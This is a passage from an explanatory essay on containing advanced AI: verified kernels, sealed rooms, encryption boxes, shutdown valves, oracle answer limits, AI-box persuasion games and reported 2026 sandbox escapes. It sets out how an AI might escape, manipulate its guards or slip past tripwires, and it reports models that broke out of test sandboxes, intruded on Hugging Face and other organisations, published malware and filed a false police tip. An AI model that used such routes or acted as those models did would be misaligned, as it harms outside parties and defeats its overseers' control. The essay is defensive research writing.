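The proofs also cover seL4 only on a single processor core, although work on several cores is under way, and a superintelligence would presumably need an enormous number of processors. Heiser adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If specifications grew in step with code, an operating system 2,000 times as large as seL4 would take four million times as much work. Dividing it into separate modules would save a lot of that work, and AI is making verification easier. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents have written over three million lines of proof for the messaging service Signal. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI agents have also proved security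 properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Keepers might not need to verify the machine that runs the AI, however. They could treat the whole machine as hostile and connect it to the outside only through one small computer running verified software. Heiser describes a similar arrangement within a single machine, where untrusted programs can communicate only through a trusted one that acts as a firewall. A proof about the small computer would cover only the intended channel, so the keepers would depend on the building to block any other channels.

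### What a container has to do

Blocking the exits is only part of the job if the keepers also want to study what is inside. *The AGI Containment Problem* sets out six requirements for a container in which researchers could test a system they don't understand:

- It blocks channels that nobody intended, including radio interference and information that survives from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that programmers see what the system is really computing.
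- It has tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail.
- It gives the same result when researchers repeat a test with the same inputs.
- It can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- It keeps tests running at the same time from communicating with each other.

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though *The AGI Containment Problem* predicted that people could build a container largely from existing techniques. seL4's proofs are mainly relevant to the first and last requirements. Keepers who only wanted to lock a system away could drop several of the others, but they would lose most of their chances of noticing an attack.

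A system might attack its container without wanting to be free. The paper describes a hypothetical AI trained to get the highest possible score in a *Super Mario* game. The AI finds a bug that sets the score to the largest number the game can store, then discovers that the software around the game can store larger ones. It breaks into that software to raise its score again, treating the bugs in both programs as part of the game. It is then running on an ordinary server, perhaps able to see the Internet.

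Since any one component may have a flaw, the 2016 paper recommends several layers, with the alarms in the outer ones, where a system attacking an inner layer can't easily see them. Babcock and colleagues add in their 2017 guidelines that the layers should work in different ways, so that a method for breaking one doesn't break them all. Alarms help even if every layer can be broken. Suppose a system can get through each of three layers, but has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm at each. If an alarm always stops it, it escapes only one time in eight. A fast system could get through all three before a person reacted, so the alarm would have to cut the power automatically.

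Testing such a container is difficult because nobody has a superintelligence to test it with, and nobody would want to use one if they did. The 2016 paper suggests putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see whether they can escape. This would catch many mistakes. But the 2017 guidelines cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can design a system that they themselves cannot break. Likewise, humanity might build a container that no human can break but a superintelligence can. Proofs are therefore especially valuable, because a proven property holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

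### A room designed to hold a person and an AI

Few people have described the physical part of an enclosure in any detail. Michael Cohen and colleagues did so in their proposal for an agent called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic AI". Their plan puts a human operator in a sealed room with the computer. The operator gives the agent information and rewards, and cannot leave until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent may have completely won over the operator, so the room has to hold both even if they cooperate.

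Cohen sketched the room in a forum discussion of the proposal. The operator sits in a glass box. A vacuum surrounds the glass box, followed by a concrete box, a second vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, and its screen is visible through the glass. The operator types by blocking laser beams with a hand. If air leaks into either vacuum, sensors trigger the erasure of the computer's memory and set off explosives that destroy everything, presumably including the operator. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, disarms the explosives and unlocks the doors.

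The design relies on physics more than on the quality of any lock. Cohen assumes that information can travel only in moving matter, light or gravitational waves.

1. Matter can't leave the glass box without letting air into the vacuum, which sets off the explosives.
2. The Faraday cage stops light and radio waves.
3. Sound is very faint in a good vacuum, and gravitational waves from anything in the room would be fainter still. Machinery outside can make enough random noise to drown both.

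To decide how much noise is enough, the designers would work out how much energy the operator and computer could put into a signal. They can limit the computer's share by capping its power supply, and even the cleverest code wouldn't give the captive more energy. Cohen had not done the calculations, but he expected the noise needed for gravitational waves to be practically zero.

The original description states that no information leaves while the door is closed, but one reader pointed out that builders have to make this true and can't assume it. Information also leaves by design when the door opens, because the operator remembers everything the agent said. At that point, Cohen and colleagues rely on the agent's goals for protection, since it is supposed to care only about rewards within the episode.

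### Physics that nobody knows yet

A commenter on the forum thought the room was thoroughly engineered but still would not trust it with a superintelligence. The commenter argued that people can't prove an action is physically impossible, only that it is impossible according to some model of physics. The difference hardly matters for ordinary engineering, but a superintelligence might understand physics better than the room's designers. It might also not need anyone outside to receive a signal, because an unknown effect could move matter directly or spill over into a known channel. Babcock and colleagues mention a similar idea, that a system might choose computations that set off unknown effects in its own processor.

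This objection has some historical support. An engineer in 1850 who put an electrical machine in a windowless stone room with no wires leading out might have thought it could send nothing. But electric sparks give off radio waves, which pass through stone, and Heinrich Hertz didn't demonstrate radio waves until the 1880s. The engineer would have reasoned soundly from an incomplete list of channels. This is Lampson's worry about covert channels, applied to nature instead of an operating system.

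An unknown channel may not be a useful one, though. Neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth, were also missing from the physics of 1850. A captive then could not have used them, because producing them in quantity takes nuclear reactions and detecting them takes huge instruments. Physicists have since tested matter at everyday energies very thoroughly. A new effect would have to be weak enough for all their experiments to have missed it, yet strong enough for a computer to produce using only currents and heat. That combination seems unlikely, but logic alone can't rule it out.

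Cohen replied that people could still give a probability to the assumption. For a given amount of energy and power, they could ask how likely it is that a person and a computer in isolation could send information by any route not on the list. The overall risk then splits into two parts:

chance of escape ≤ chance that an assumption fails in a way the captive can use + chance of escape if every assumption holds

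A proof can bring the last term close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the other one. The keepers could estimate that term by breaking it into steps: there must be an unknown channel, the machine must be able to produce a signal in it, the captive must work out how, and the signal must have some useful effect outside. If they give these steps chances of 10%, 1%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the total is one in 100,000. A pessimist who gives each step 50% gets about 6%. Neither set of figures comes from data, so the calculation is better for showing where people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

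Keepers could also guard against a danger they can't identify. Capping the machine's electrical power and moving it further from anything it might affect should weaken many kinds of signal, known or unknown. Keepers can also hide information about the hardware's behaviour, such as its error rates, so that the machine has fewer results to test its theories against. Adding noise is less reliable, because keepers can only add it to channels they know about. More walls may not help if a single effect passes through all of them.

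The objection is a good reason never to describe an enclosure as certain to hold, but it doesn't support Bostrom's prediction that the system will get out sooner or later. Even with unlimited time, the risk of escape can't exceed the chance that physics allows a usable channel through these particular walls. Switching the machine on is therefore more like making a single bet than taking on a risk that adds up every year.

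The commenter also argued that a secure box is unnecessary if the AI doesn't want to leave, and that an AI that can't leave doesn't need to be safe, although it won't be very useful. This would be a good argument if the keepers knew which kind of AI and box they had. They will be unsure about both, so they have good reason to want both a safe AI and a secure box.

### Running the system in code

Walls are meant to stop signals from getting out, but another approach lets signals out and makes them meaningless. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed running the whole AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

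Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 100 to each and hand over 103 and 104. The stranger returns 207, and you subtract 200 to get 7. This toy version is easy to break and only handles addition. Craig Gentry found the first scheme that can handle any computation. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes how a worker without the secret key can perform the computation and return a still-encrypted result.

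Christiano's box works as follows:

1. The keepers encrypt the AI's program with a public key. They store the matching secret key well away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted program. The AI can think as usual and study any data the keepers have given it, but everything in the machine's memory looks like random numbers to anyone without the secret key.
3. The AI writes an answer, also encrypted, and the keepers destroy the AI.
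4. An automatic test examines the answer while it is still encrypted. The keepers decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it did, they decrypt the result. Otherwise they learn nothing more.

In Christiano's example, the answer is a new AI that the test can confirm is friendly to people. The keepers also run that AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The guarantee comes from the encryption. If the AI could affect the outside world in a way that some feasible computation could detect, someone watching from outside could tell a machine running the AI from one running a harmless program of the same size. That would break the encryption, which is secure only if nobody can tell two encrypted programs apart. The argument covers heat, radio waves and power use. It also helps with unknown physics, because a signal that leaves the machine through a channel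 nobody has thought of is still encrypted.

The encryption must be secure, and the key must stay secret. Gentry's scheme is secure only if a certain mathematical problem about lattices, or regular grids of points, is too hard to solve. No one has proved that it is, and a superintelligence might be good at such problems. As for the key, Christiano warns that computers give off traces of it whenever they use it. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* aims for a scheme that, like Shannon's one-time pad, doesn't depend on any problem being hard. Keepers who only wanted to store an AI could destroy the key and every unencrypted copy of the AI. After that, not even a keeper who had changed sides could let it out.

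Some readers of Christiano's post doubted the test more than the box. Yudkowsky thought checking an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence would require much stronger methods of proof than building a friendly one from scratch. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, but thought people might be underestimating how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Anyone who keeps an oracle faces this problem, and encryption doesn't make it easier or harder.

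The extra computation is a more serious obstacle. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a forum post about the practicality of Christiano's idea, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation. On the same hardware, a day's work would take almost three years at the low end and about 2,700 years at the high end. The post also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally, which is a greater slowdown than its own upper estimate. Special chips might eventually reduce the factor to between 10 and 100, but the post argues that they are unlikely to arrive soon enough and that companies are unlikely to accept even that much extra computation.

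These figures make the cryptographic box hopeless for a laboratory in a race, though not obviously for one that needs only a few answers. The slowness also offers some protection. At the high end of the range, the box would slow a mind from a million times its keepers' speed to about their own, so the hazards that come from its thinking would build up a million times more slowly.

Whoever holds the key decides whether to release the AI or its answers, so a box that works well concentrates power. *FHE Can't Save Us* compares this danger to that of a hostile AI and suggests dividing the key among several countries or institutions, so that a minimum number of them must agree to decrypt. If any three of five holders can open the box, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to do so, the chance of a wrongful opening is a little under 1%. The holders' judgements may not be independent,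 particularly if they all fear the same rival. Any three holders could also keep the box shut when it should be opened.

The post proposes that the same parties also share the computing, so that none of them sees all of it, and estimates the overhead at 100 times or more. A reader proposed using shared computing instead of homomorphic encryption, saying it would be far faster and would not rely on any mathematical problem being hard. But shared computing keeps a secret only if enough of the parties refuse to pool what they have, so the keepers would have to rely more on one another.

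### A sandbox with an off switch outside

All these designs are meant to stop the AI from breaking through the last wall. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving the AI something harmless to do once it has broken through an earlier wall. The AI runs in an inner sandbox inside a much stronger outer one, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between the two. Its main goal is to be shut down with that button, and if it can't do that, it should help its users.

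Conitzer would make the inner sandbox deliberately weak, so that any ability dangerous enough to worry people would also let the AI reach the button quickly. For example, if the keepers fear that the AI will gain free access to the Internet, they can set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as anybody visits it. An AI that gained this access, or learned to talk a person into visiting the page, would use that ability to switch itself off. Babcock and colleagues want tripwires that the system can't examine, since it will try to avoid them, whereas Conitzer's AI knows where the tripwire is and tries to reach it.

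The paper sketches a proof that a developer using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- Whatever combination of abilities would make an AI dangerous, some weaker combination is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- The developer tries an AI between those two levels before building the dangerous one.
- That AI goes straight to the button and presses it.
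- The developer then stops building stronger AIs.

If all the assumptions hold, the proof is short, because a weaker AI would have shut itself down before the dangerous one existed, and the work would have ended there. Conitzer uses this to show how much has to go right. Abilities might jump suddenly from harmless to dangerous. Training might produce an AI with some other goal, or one that pursues shutdown so strongly that it first changes the world to make sure nobody restarts it. The last assumption may be the weakest, since a developer whose product keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox slightly and try again.

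Unlimited time causes trouble even if the AI does just what its designers wanted. It might work inside the inner sandbox for years, until people relied heavily on it, and then find the way to the button. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that an AI will find immediately or never.

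## Can a sealed system be useful without being let out?

A system can stay sealed forever and still be useless, because it can't design a drug for its keepers or even signal that it has finished thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that a perfectly leakproof AI is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful or interesting only if it affects people in some way, even if only by letting them observe it. The forum commenter who distrusted Cohen's sealed room also expected an AI that can't get out to be of little use.

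Any channel that can carry a useful answer might also carry a harmful one, but a channel can be valuable even if it carries very little information. A smoke alarm, for example, has only two states and saves lives. The practical problem for keepers is working out how little information they can let out while still getting something useful.

### Counting the possible answers

If the keepers ask an oracle 20 questions and accept only yes or no answers, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible transcripts. This is true even when later questions depend on earlier answers, as long as the keepers choose their questions by a fixed rule. A 2,000-letter page of ordinary prose allows far more possibilities, about 10⁶⁰² at roughly one bit per letter, which is a low estimate for English.

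The count of possible transcripts must include every difference the keepers might notice. If the oracle can also decline to answer, the number rises to almost 3.5 billion. If it must answer but can choose any second of the next minute to do so, each question has 120 distinguishable replies, and there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ transcripts. Keepers can avoid these additional transcripts by releasing every answer at a fixed time and treating silence as a no.

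If even one of a million possible transcripts would lead the keepers to do something disastrous, the chance of harm could be much higher than one in a million, because the oracle chooses which transcript they see. A hostile oracle that knew which one was disastrous would pick it. With ten questions there are only 1,024 transcripts, so the keepers could decide beforehand what they would do after each one. At a minute each, those decisions would take about 17 hours. With 20 questions, they would take two years without a break. If the keepers stick to their decisions, the oracle can only choose among actions they have already approved, though they may have approved something harmful by mistake.

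There is also a limit that doesn't require anyone to read every transcript. Imagine that the keepers get their n answers by tossing coins and then act on them as usual. Every transcript is equally likely, so the chance of disaster is the average over all 2ⁿ of them. The worst transcript can't be worse than all of them added together, which gives

chance of disaster with the oracle ≤ 2ⁿ × chance of disaster with coin tosses

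If replacing the oracle's answers with coin tosses would lead to disaster one time in a billion, ten answers from the oracle can raise the risk to at most about one in a million, and 20 answers can raise it to at most about 0.1%. With 40 answers, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it is of no use to the keepers.

This limit holds however intelligent the oracle is, as long as it affects the keepers only through its answers. The risk with coin tosses is hard to measure. Keepers could rehearse with random answers, but no practical number of rehearsals would establish a risk as low as one in a billion. The limit also covers only one session. A thousand independent sessions at 0.1% each would bring the total risk to about 63%.

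The same arithmetic limits the benefits. Coin tosses will almost never produce the design of a new drug, and 20 answers can't improve those odds by more than a factor of about a million. Answers are much more useful for choosing among things people already have. Twenty of them can pick out one compound from a library of 1,048,576, which chemists can then test like any other candidate. That could save years of work, though a hostile oracle might pick a compound whose harm the tests would miss.

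Keepers can also learn more from each bit of information they let out. An automatic test that reports a single percentage lets them learn something about the system without anyone reading its writing. A researcher who reads everything may learn more, but is also one more person the system could influence.

### The semiconductor dispute

titotal and Colbourn, who disagreed about the man in the cave, also argued about whether yes-or-no answers could free an AGI. Colbourn thought even one bit at a time would let it manipulate people by steering their beliefs. titotal asked for a plausible way in which answers about the material properties of semiconductors could persuade a handler to risk getting fired by connecting the AGI to the Internet.

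Colbourn suggested four ways an AGI asked how to improve semiconductors might use its answers to work towards escape. It might answer truthfully, hoping that people would use the improved semiconductors to build a more powerful version of it with a better chance of escape. It might give a few obviously wrong answers so that staff would examine it on less secure machines. It might make its handlers curious enough to ask about other things, then steer them towards personal matters. Or it might hide code in answers that looked random, hoping people would unwittingly run it while trying to understand them.

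titotal replied that the more powerful version would still have to break out. Diagnostic machines are part of any competent enclosure, and an AGI that misbehaves on purpose risks being replaced by one with different goals. A second person reading the logs could stop handlers from asking about anything except semiconductors. As for the code, people who saw nonsense would assume that somebody had made a programming mistake.

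On the narrow question, titotal has the stronger argument. Most of Colbourn's routes require the keepers to break a simple rule, and a second reader makes that less likely. But the truthful answer doesn't require anyone to break a rule. The keepers would be using the system exactly as they intended, and each success would give them a reason to build a stronger one and ask it more. They could end up with a system that the old rules can no longer contain, though this wouldn't be an escape because they would have permitted every step.

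They also disagreed about how good the enclosure had to be. titotal compared it to a nuclear reactor, which people can make safe if they are willing to pay for it. Colbourn answered that there have been serious reactor accidents, and that with AGI there must be none at all. titotal didn't think one escape would mean certain doom, because the AGI might be irrational or might attack too early.

### Limiting what the system knows

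A proposal called input boxing limits the information that goes into the enclosure instead of the answers that come out. It starts from a theorem in Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). A controller that observes a system can reduce its disorder more than a controller working blind can, but by at most one extra bit for each bit it observes. A thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature because it measures the temperature, whereas a heater on a timer can't respond to an open window.

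To apply this to a captive AI, let C be the information about the outside that it has at the start. Its available information at time T is then

I(T) = C + information gathered by time T − information used by time T

Suppose the easiest escape requires an amount of information I(X) about the outside. The proposal counts the AI as boxed as long as I(T) is less than I(X). The AI's intelligence doesn't appear in this condition, and the proposal even assumes the AI draws every possible conclusion from what it knows.

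If a door has 1,024 equally likely codes, opening it for certain on the first try requires ten bits of information about the code. A captive that has learned three bits has narrowed the code down to 128 possibilities, and no amount of thought will narrow it further. It still has a one in 128 chance of guessing correctly on the first try, so the condition doesn't make escape impossible. Each missing bit halves the chance that one guess succeeds, so the keepers must also limit the number of guesses.

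Subtracting the information the AI has used also looks doubtful, since a captive that has used a door code still knows it. Information does lose value when the world changes, and one suggested refinement is to delay everything that goes in by at least 24 hours. This would hamper an AI trying to trade shares but would do little to stop one that knew how people think.

Three conditions are hard to meet in practice. The AI must start with little relevant knowledge, which rules out a model trained on most of the Internet. It must not pick up information by accident, as it might if nearby voices or magnetic fields slightly disturbed a crude camera's picture. It must also be unable to use a small piece of information to get a larger one. The researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a short password that unlocks a long message. Defenders of input boxing reply that the password is useless to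 an AI that can't go on to read the message.

People make that last condition especially difficult. A captive may need ten bits to open the door on its own, but its keeper already knows the code and can supply the missing bits if persuaded. I(X) may therefore be quite small for any system that talks to people, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Input boxing looks more promising for a system that needs few facts about the world. titotal thought it would be relatively easy to box an AGI built for mathematics with no information about the outside world. Such a system could work from axioms, and a simple program could check its proofs. It would be much less useful to a doctor, who needs a system that knows about human bodies. Giving it any such facts would also reveal something about its keepers.

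### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who couldn't imagine anything an AI might type that would make them release it. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he ran his experiments to show that these people were wrong. In each one, one person plays a captive AI and another plays the guard, who alone can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the AI wins if the guard decides to let it out.

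The rules, as Yudkowsky set them out after the first two trials, favour each side in different ways:

- The person playing the AI may lie, and decides the result of any test within the story. If the guard demands a cure for cancer, the AI can simply announce that it has supplied one.
- The AI may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the guard into typing the words of release doesn't count.
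- The guard must keep talking, but can refuse every argument, drop out of character or be as unreasonable as they like.
- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and say it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from studying how he won or training guards to resist the argument.

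He played the AI five times. In March 2002 he offered Nathan Russell $10 for holding out, and in July he offered David McFadzean $20, but both let him out. The only agreed rules then were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the restrictions on the AI that were added later. His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them.

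Yudkowsky played the other three games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, as he explains in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). They seemed more curious than convinced that nobody could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first of these games and lost the next two. Then he stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. His only hint about his method is that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

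Justin Corwin ran 26 more trials and got out in many but not all of them. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing Containment*, these trials had no time limit, and Corwin approached the guards, whereas Yudkowsky's guards had approached him. Another player, who researched his opponents beforehand, had three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. Most of the conversations remain private, but LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists one trial with a published log.

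We can't use these numbers to estimate how often real guards would fail. Even if Yudkowsky had picked the guards at random, which he didn't, three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, complains that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. The guards he beat had to disagree with him about boxing before he would play them, so "followers" is an odd word for them, but they did belong to a small circle that took such arguments unusually seriously. The money at stake also changed between the early games and the later ones, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

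The guard who lost the first high-stakes game later explained having tried to be indifferent to the money, mainly out of interest in Yudkowsky's methods. This guard doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. Losing didn't turn the guard against containment. Russell Wallace, one of the two guards who held out, wrote in a commentary on his game that he had seriously considered release throughout but was never close to agreeing.

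The games show that some people who feel certain they would refuse to release an AI will change their minds after a conversation with another human. A guard's confidence is therefore not a reliable safeguard, but the games are much weaker evidence about a well-run laboratory. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game with no money at stake, and a guard who loses such a game has released nothing. A real guard might be far more careful. But release could also bring real benefits, and a guard who believed the AI could cure a dying relative would feel a temptation that no game can reproduce.

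The human players also had handicaps that a superintelligence wouldn't have. They were no cleverer than their opponents, and most had only a few hours, while a real guard might do the job for years. On the other hand, a player can look up the guard in advance, which keepers could prevent a sealed AI from doing. The rules also give the guard sole power to release the AI and forbid the guard from consulting friends. Any sensible laboratory would have several people read the conversation and require a majority to approve a release.

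Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of guards but didn't have time to do it himself. A group might be harder to persuade than a single guard, since every member can report a suspicious conversation. But the AI might be able to divide the group if it could talk to the members separately and convince each that another was about to give in.

### Measuring AI persuasion

Experiments with real AI systems avoid some of these problems. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, reported by Clark (2025) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, compared a model with people who were offered money for successfully steering quiz-takers towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. The model was more persuasive, and it could mislead quiz-takers as well as help them. The ability to mislead matters more for containment. However, it is much easier to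 change someone's quiz answer than to persuade them to break a laboratory's most important rule.

KUNC's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) describes a test in a more natural setting. Over about four months, researchers used AI to write more than a thousand comments on Change My View, a forum whose members invite others to argue with them, on subjects ranging from the aggressiveness of pit bulls to living with one's parents. The researchers didn't tell the members, who were outraged when they found out. The members had asked for counterarguments, unlike guards who are instructed to ignore such arguments.

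Keepers would know that they were talking to a machine, which may protect them somewhat. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials in which 492 participants got to know a partner by text. In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Feeling close to someone probably makes people more likely to do what that person wants, though the two aren't the same.

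The label doesn't protect everyone. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose job included testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient, even though he knew it was a program. He shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and there is little reason to think it was trying to cause any of this. One case doesn't show how common such reactions are, but a single keeper who reacted like Lemoine could be enough to break containment if he were in the wrong position.

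None of these studies measured whether an AI could talk a trained guard into releasing it. In a better test, a real model would play the captive, several guards would follow written rules, and the researchers would publish the logs. The guards might earn points for each useful scientific answer they obtained and lose many more for a release. The results would show how often a set of rules fails and how much it reduces the system's usefulness.

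### Goals that end with the episode

Guards would have less to resist if the AI had nothing to gain from being let out. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter try to design such an AI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their agent, BoMAI, shares the sealed room with its operator. It chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward from the operator before the episode ends, and gives no weight to anything later.

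Suppose the agent can earn 60 points today by answering questions honestly, or 50 by spending part of the day on a plan that leads to its release next month and a million points after that. An agent that counted future points would choose the plan, but BoMAI counts only today's points, so it answers the questions.

A short horizon only works with the sealed room, because an agent connected to the Internet might take control of its own reward within a single afternoon. In the room, the operator can't open the door without ending the episode, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect its reward in time. The room only has to stay sealed until the episode ends. Planning for years would gain the agent nothing, so this design addresses the worry about unlimited time more directly than a thicker wall would.

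The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it the highest possible rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the operator is also in the room. They worry that the agent could develop a goal that involves the world outside the room.

That could happen if the agent misunderstood where its rewards come from. One model of the world might hold that the reward is the number the operator types. Another might hold that it is the number stored in a computer's records, which someone could change after the door opens. Both models fit everything the agent has seen, but only the second gives it a reason to influence events outside. The proof that the agent will settle on a harmless model depends mainly on these assumptions:

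- The agent considers a range of possible models that includes a correct one.
- Any accurate model in which outside events matter takes more memory to run than an accurate model in which they don't. The agent heavily penalises models that use more memory, so it comes to prefer the harmless one.
- The room works, so that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world and return before the episode ends.

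The memory assumption is plausible, because a model that follows events outside the room has more to keep track of. But nobody has proved that it holds for every model the agent might consider. Some harmful model might be unexpectedly compact.

The proof also shows only that the agent will very probably become harmless eventually, and it doesn't give a date. To reduce the danger in the meantime, the agent sometimes hands control to a human mentor instead of experimenting itself, and does so less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. However, the agent in the proof considers far more possible programs than any real computer could. Engineers would have to build an approximation, and a system trained on short episodes might pick up unintended longer-term goals.

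Even a perfect BoMAI would be good only at work that the operator can judge before the door opens. For a mathematical proof, the operator can run a proof checker and reward the agent if the proof is correct. But for an economic plan that will take ten years to work, the operator can reward the agent only for how convincing the plan sounds. The agent would then have no incentive to produce a plan that works when somebody carries it out.

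## What do the containment failures of 2026 show?

The enclosures AI companies used in 2026 were much simpler than BoMAI's sealed room. Most were sandboxes for testing what a model could do, often how well it could hack, and several failed. The models were well short of superintelligence. In the hacking tests, the testers had turned off the safeguards that come with public versions to measure a model's full ability.

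### From April to October

The first case became public in April. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that testers told an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sandbox with no internet connection, and it succeeded. The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model also published details of its actions online. The testers had told it to get out but apparently not to publish anything, so the posts are the clearer example of an escape.

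OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved Erdős's conjecture. Staff were using it under monitoring, in a sandbox that blocked outside access. In one test it had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and report the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the test was based on a public benchmark that takes submissions on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and submitted its result on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The company paused the model, then brought it back for limited use with a monitor that can stop a session. OpenAI didn't say when the escape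 happened.

The next day, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in sandboxes that OpenAI (2026) described as "a highly isolated environment", with no direct internet access. However, the models could install software through a package service that was connected to the internet, and they got out by exploiting unknown flaws in that service.

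The agents reached the internet on 8 July, a day after OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests following an earlier problem. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got online, and its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day.

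OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents in training had reached the internet through the same service by 26 May, and one internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to the hacking tests, but they advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. Some staff had therefore noticed parts of the problem, but the people handling the July response didn't understand what those parts meant. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports, somewhat imprecisely, that staff failed to notice for weeks.

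OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to find hidden data on a simulated network and told they had no internet access. But they did, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

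Anthropic found these three cases within two days of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

In other cases, the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations during one of the institute's hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal.

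In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it marked as spam.

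### Was any enclosure fully sealed?

None of these enclosures was fully sealed. Some were designed to come close to the oracle grade, since the model was supposed to work only on machines inside the sandbox and return a result. But all of them held agents whose tools could reach the outside.

| Enclosure | Grade on paper | Outward connection | Grade in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's sandbox | Oracle | A link that the sandbox failed to block | Agent with tools |
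| OpenAI's long-running model | Agent with tools | Slack, and a flaw in the sandbox | Agent with tools |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Agent with tools | The package service | Agent with tools |
| Anthropic's hacking tests with its partner | Oracle | The internet, left open by mistake | Agent with tools |
| The UK institute's test and the police website case | Agent with tools | The internet, left open on purpose | Agent with tools |

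The entry for Mythos Preview is partly an inference. A model can't send email from a machine with no physical link to anything else, so "no internet connection" must have meant that software was blocking the connection.

A sandbox of this kind also differs from a snow globe because the model runs outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated computers that carry out the actions a model requests. The model needs a connection to the sandbox to send those requests. Even the stricter advice that Anthropic now gives outside testers, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), allows that one connection. The failures of 2026 are therefore direct evidence about enclosures around a model's tools, but only indirect evidence about a building with a superintelligence locked inside.

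### Setup errors or human nature?

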